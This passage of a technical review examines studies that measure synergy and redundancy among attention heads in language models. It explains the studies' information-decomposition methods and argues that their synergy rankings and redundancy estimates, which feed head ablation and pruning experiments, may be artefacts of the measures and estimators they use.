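Larger units avoid some of these choices but introduce others. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used attention heads, which move information between tokens, as their units in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts, which are subnetworks, and the model activates only a few of them for each token.

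The models generated 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to dialogues about grief. A head outputs a vector at every token, and the researchers reduced it to its length, or norm. This gave one number per head and token. For every pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the present activity carries about the next step:

I(X_{1,t}, X_{2,t}; X_{1,t+1}, X_{2,t+1})

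The information in a pair of heads at one step can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic. It can take any of the same four forms one step later, so there are 16 parts. The researchers used two of them, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. For each head, they averaged each of these over all pairs that included it. They then ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted one rank from the other.

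Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. This pattern appeared in all the model families. In Pythia-1B it was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

The researchers then disabled heads, starting with the most synergistic, which changed the model's predictions more than disabling heads in random order. They also added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic heads and least when it affected the most redundant ones.

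In a final experiment, they trained only half of the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, training the most synergistic half worked better than training a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the most redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A modest gain in accuracy can give a large g if the five runs are similar, so these values do not show how many more problems the model solved. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

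These interventions compare heads at different depths, because the most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers while randomly selected heads are spread over the whole model. Heads in the middle might matter more for mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. Ablation studies of image classifiers controlled for depth in a similar way, by ranking units within layers.

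### Synergy about what?

This decomposition measures information about the heads' own future activity, not about a task variable, so high synergy does not show that the heads jointly represent grammar, quantities or anything else in the prompt. Two on/off heads that switch at random, but always match in some responses and always differ in others, have 1 bit of persistent synergy even if the match has nothing to do with the task. Conversely, suppose two heads match when the current word is a noun and differ otherwise. If nouns occur unpredictably and each head is otherwise random, the pair has 1 bit of synergy about whether the word is a noun and none about its own future.

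The study's methods name I_min as the redundancy measure, but Riedl and Rosas write that the study used the minimum rule, even though Rosas is an author of both papers. Either rule can report synergy between unrelated heads. Suppose two independent on/off heads start in random states and then keep them. Together they carry 2 bits about their next state. Solving the equations for the 16 parts gives 0 bits of persistent redundancy and 2 bits of persistent synergy, and the other nonzero parts, four of +1 bit and four of −1 bit, cancel out. Middle-layer heads could therefore rank as synergistic because their norms are steady and unrelated to each other, rather than because they integrate information. This would also fit the ablation results, since heads that do not duplicate each other are harder to replace.

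Reducing a head to its norm discards the direction of its output. A head that outputs one vector for nouns and the opposite vector for verbs has the same norm for both. Rotating the output does not change the norm, but other changes of coordinates can. For example, stretching a head's output in one direction and shrinking the weights that read that direction by the same factor leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but changes the norms and possibly the synergy.

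Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and that they left out the feedforward layers, which contain the neurons Gurnee and colleagues studied. Riedl and Rosas add that the result covers only synergy between two heads, the usual limit of pairwise averages. The study shows that the temporal relations between heads change with training and depth, and that the heads it identifies matter for performance, but it does not test whether middle layers represent task variables in a distributed way.

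### Redundant triples of heads

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, also treats heads as units, but looks at groups of three. The theory describes each head as a player in a game and assigns an energy to every group. After several simplifying assumptions, this energy is the joint entropy of the heads' outputs. The contribution of a pair is then the mutual information between its heads, and the contribution of a triple is

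H₁₂ + H₁₃ + H₂₃ − H₁ − H₂ − H₃ − H₁₂₃

where H₁₂ is the joint entropy of heads 1 and 2, and so on. A negative value indicates redundancy. The general formula in the main text has the opposite sign, but the appendix gives the sign that matches the reported results. There is again no task variable.

Bouchaffra ran 500 school mathematics problems through the models and reduced each head's output to the positions of the tokens that received the most attention. In the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT, every group of three heads had a negative value, such as −5.403 for one group in GPT-2. Bouchaffra concludes that heads in early layers are redundant in groups of three.

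These values may instead result from the plug-in estimate. Nearly all the pairs in BERT had a value of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. The estimate gives this value when every head has a different output for each of the 500 problems. Each head and each group of heads then has an estimated entropy of ln 500, so each pair appears to share 6.215 nats and each triple has a value of −6.215. Three heads with unrelated outputs would produce the same results, provided that no head repeated an output. Shuffling the problems separately for each head would not change the results either.

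The result for GPT-2 fits the same explanation. One of the three heads had a lower entropy than the others, and the lowest pair values in its layer were about 5.4. If all the other entropies are at their maximum, a pair that includes this head has a value equal to the head's entropy, and a triple that includes it has the negative of that value. The −5.403 would then measure how varied one head's output is, not how the three heads interact. Measuring redundancy would require many more problems or a coarser description of the outputs.

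Bouchaffra also used the entropies to decide which heads to remove from GPT-2. A head's score is its entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with every other head in the layer. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads reduced computation by 18% and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. When about 12% of heads or fewer were removed, random removal sometimes did better.

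This score does not identify redundant heads. If two identical heads each have an entropy of 1 bit, each scores 1.5, while an independent head with the same entropy scores 1, so the method would remove the independent head and keep both copies. When entropies are near their maximum, a head's score also depends mainly on its own entropy. The pruning result may show only that GPT-2 can do without some of the heads whose output varies least. Comparing it with pruning by entropy alone would test this.
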